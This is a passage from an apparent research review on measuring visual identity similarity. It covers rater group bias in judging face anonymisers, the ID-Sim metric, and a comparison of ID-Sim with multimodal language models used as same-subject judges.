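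Either explanation is a problem for a single human standard of similarity. Suppose one anonymiser mostly changes hair length and another mostly changes skin colour. Raters who follow the own-group pattern would probably see a bigger change from the first tool, while those who follow the other-group pattern might see a bigger change from the second. A measure trained on everyone's answers would give a single ranking that depended on how many raters of each kind the researchers recruited.

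AlignFace agreed better with own-group than with other-group judgements. Huang, Zhang and Lim suggest that the uneven mix of faces in the training data may be responsible, and recommend adapting such measures to particular groups of viewers. PerFace's labels come from only 18 annotators, and Kumagai and colleagues call for larger and more diverse datasets.

For a privacy test, the choice of raters should depend on who is likely to see the picture. A photograph in a local newspaper will mostly reach people from the area, who may have a different ethnic mix from the users of an online survey site. Some of the newspaper's readers will also know the person in the photograph, but none of the studies in this section recruited raters because they knew the person pictured.

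### ID-Sim and language models as judges

Developers of image generators also need to know whether a particular dog, handbag or toy still looks like the same one in a new picture. In *ID-Sim*, Chae, Kolkin and colleagues (2026) trained a general measure of this, meant to ignore changes in background, pose and lighting but respond to small changes in the object itself.

ID-Sim defines identity by visible properties such as shape, texture and colour. Two identical screwdrivers therefore count as the same object, while a repainted chair counts as a different one, as does a kitten that has grown into a cat. Applied to people, this definition would seem to treat perfectly identical twins as one person and somebody photographed at 8 and 40 as two. That suits a developer who wants a character to look the same in every picture, but a passport check needs nearly the opposite.

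The training data consisted of 10,000 triplets, each with a reference picture, a match and a non-match. The pictures came from collections of landmarks, artworks, clothes, animals and everyday objects, and none of the listed collections is a set of human faces. Image-editing software created extra matches by changing the surroundings and extra non-matches by slightly changing the object.

ID-Sim did better than seven other measures in 48 of 49 comparisons, including tests on pets and cattle. On the project's website, Chae and colleagues report that it responds strongly to changes in identity and only weakly to changes in background, viewpoint and lighting.

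There is some evidence that ID-Sim works on pictures of people. *Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation* (2026) applied it to 287 pairs of pictures from UniPortrait, a portrait generator. In both reported comparisons, average likeness to the reference pictures changed in the same direction whether measured by ID-Sim or by Buffalo_L, a face recogniser. This supports the study's conclusion, but two measures can show the same direction of average change and still differ on many individual pictures.

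Researchers can also show two pictures to a language model that accepts images and ask whether they show the same subject. Chae and colleagues compared ID-Sim with three such models on generated pictures. For Subjects2K, people labelled whether each pair showed the same subject, and the score is average precision, which is 1 if every matching pair ranks above every other pair. For DreamBench++, people rated how well a picture preserves its subject, and the score is the rank correlation with those ratings.

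| Judge | Subjects2K | DreamBench++ |
|---|---|---|
| ID-Sim | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Gemini | 0.34 | 0.70 |

ID-Sim agreed best with the ratings on Subjects2K, but GPT-4o agreed best on DreamBench++, where it scored 0.75 and GPT-5 scored 0.36. GPT-4o received the prompts that came with the two benchmarks, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini received a new prompt about preserving identity, so the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could come from the model, the prompt or both. Chae and colleagues also consider the DreamBench++ ratings noisy, because few annotators rated each picture.

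These tests covered many kinds of subject, so they don't show how well a language model can match faces. Models newer than those tested may also do better. Chae and colleagues add that language models' answers can change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next, and that using them to judge large numbers of pictures is impractical.

A test on faces would need same-person and different-person pairs of real photographs, with several wordings of the question and repeated runs. Researchers could then report the false match and false non-match rates for the language model's answers and compare them with a recogniser's. They would also have to crop the photographs, since the model might otherwise base its answer on the clothes or the room. The model might also identify famous subjects, in which case its answers would be more like those of someone who already knew the face than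 those of a stranger.
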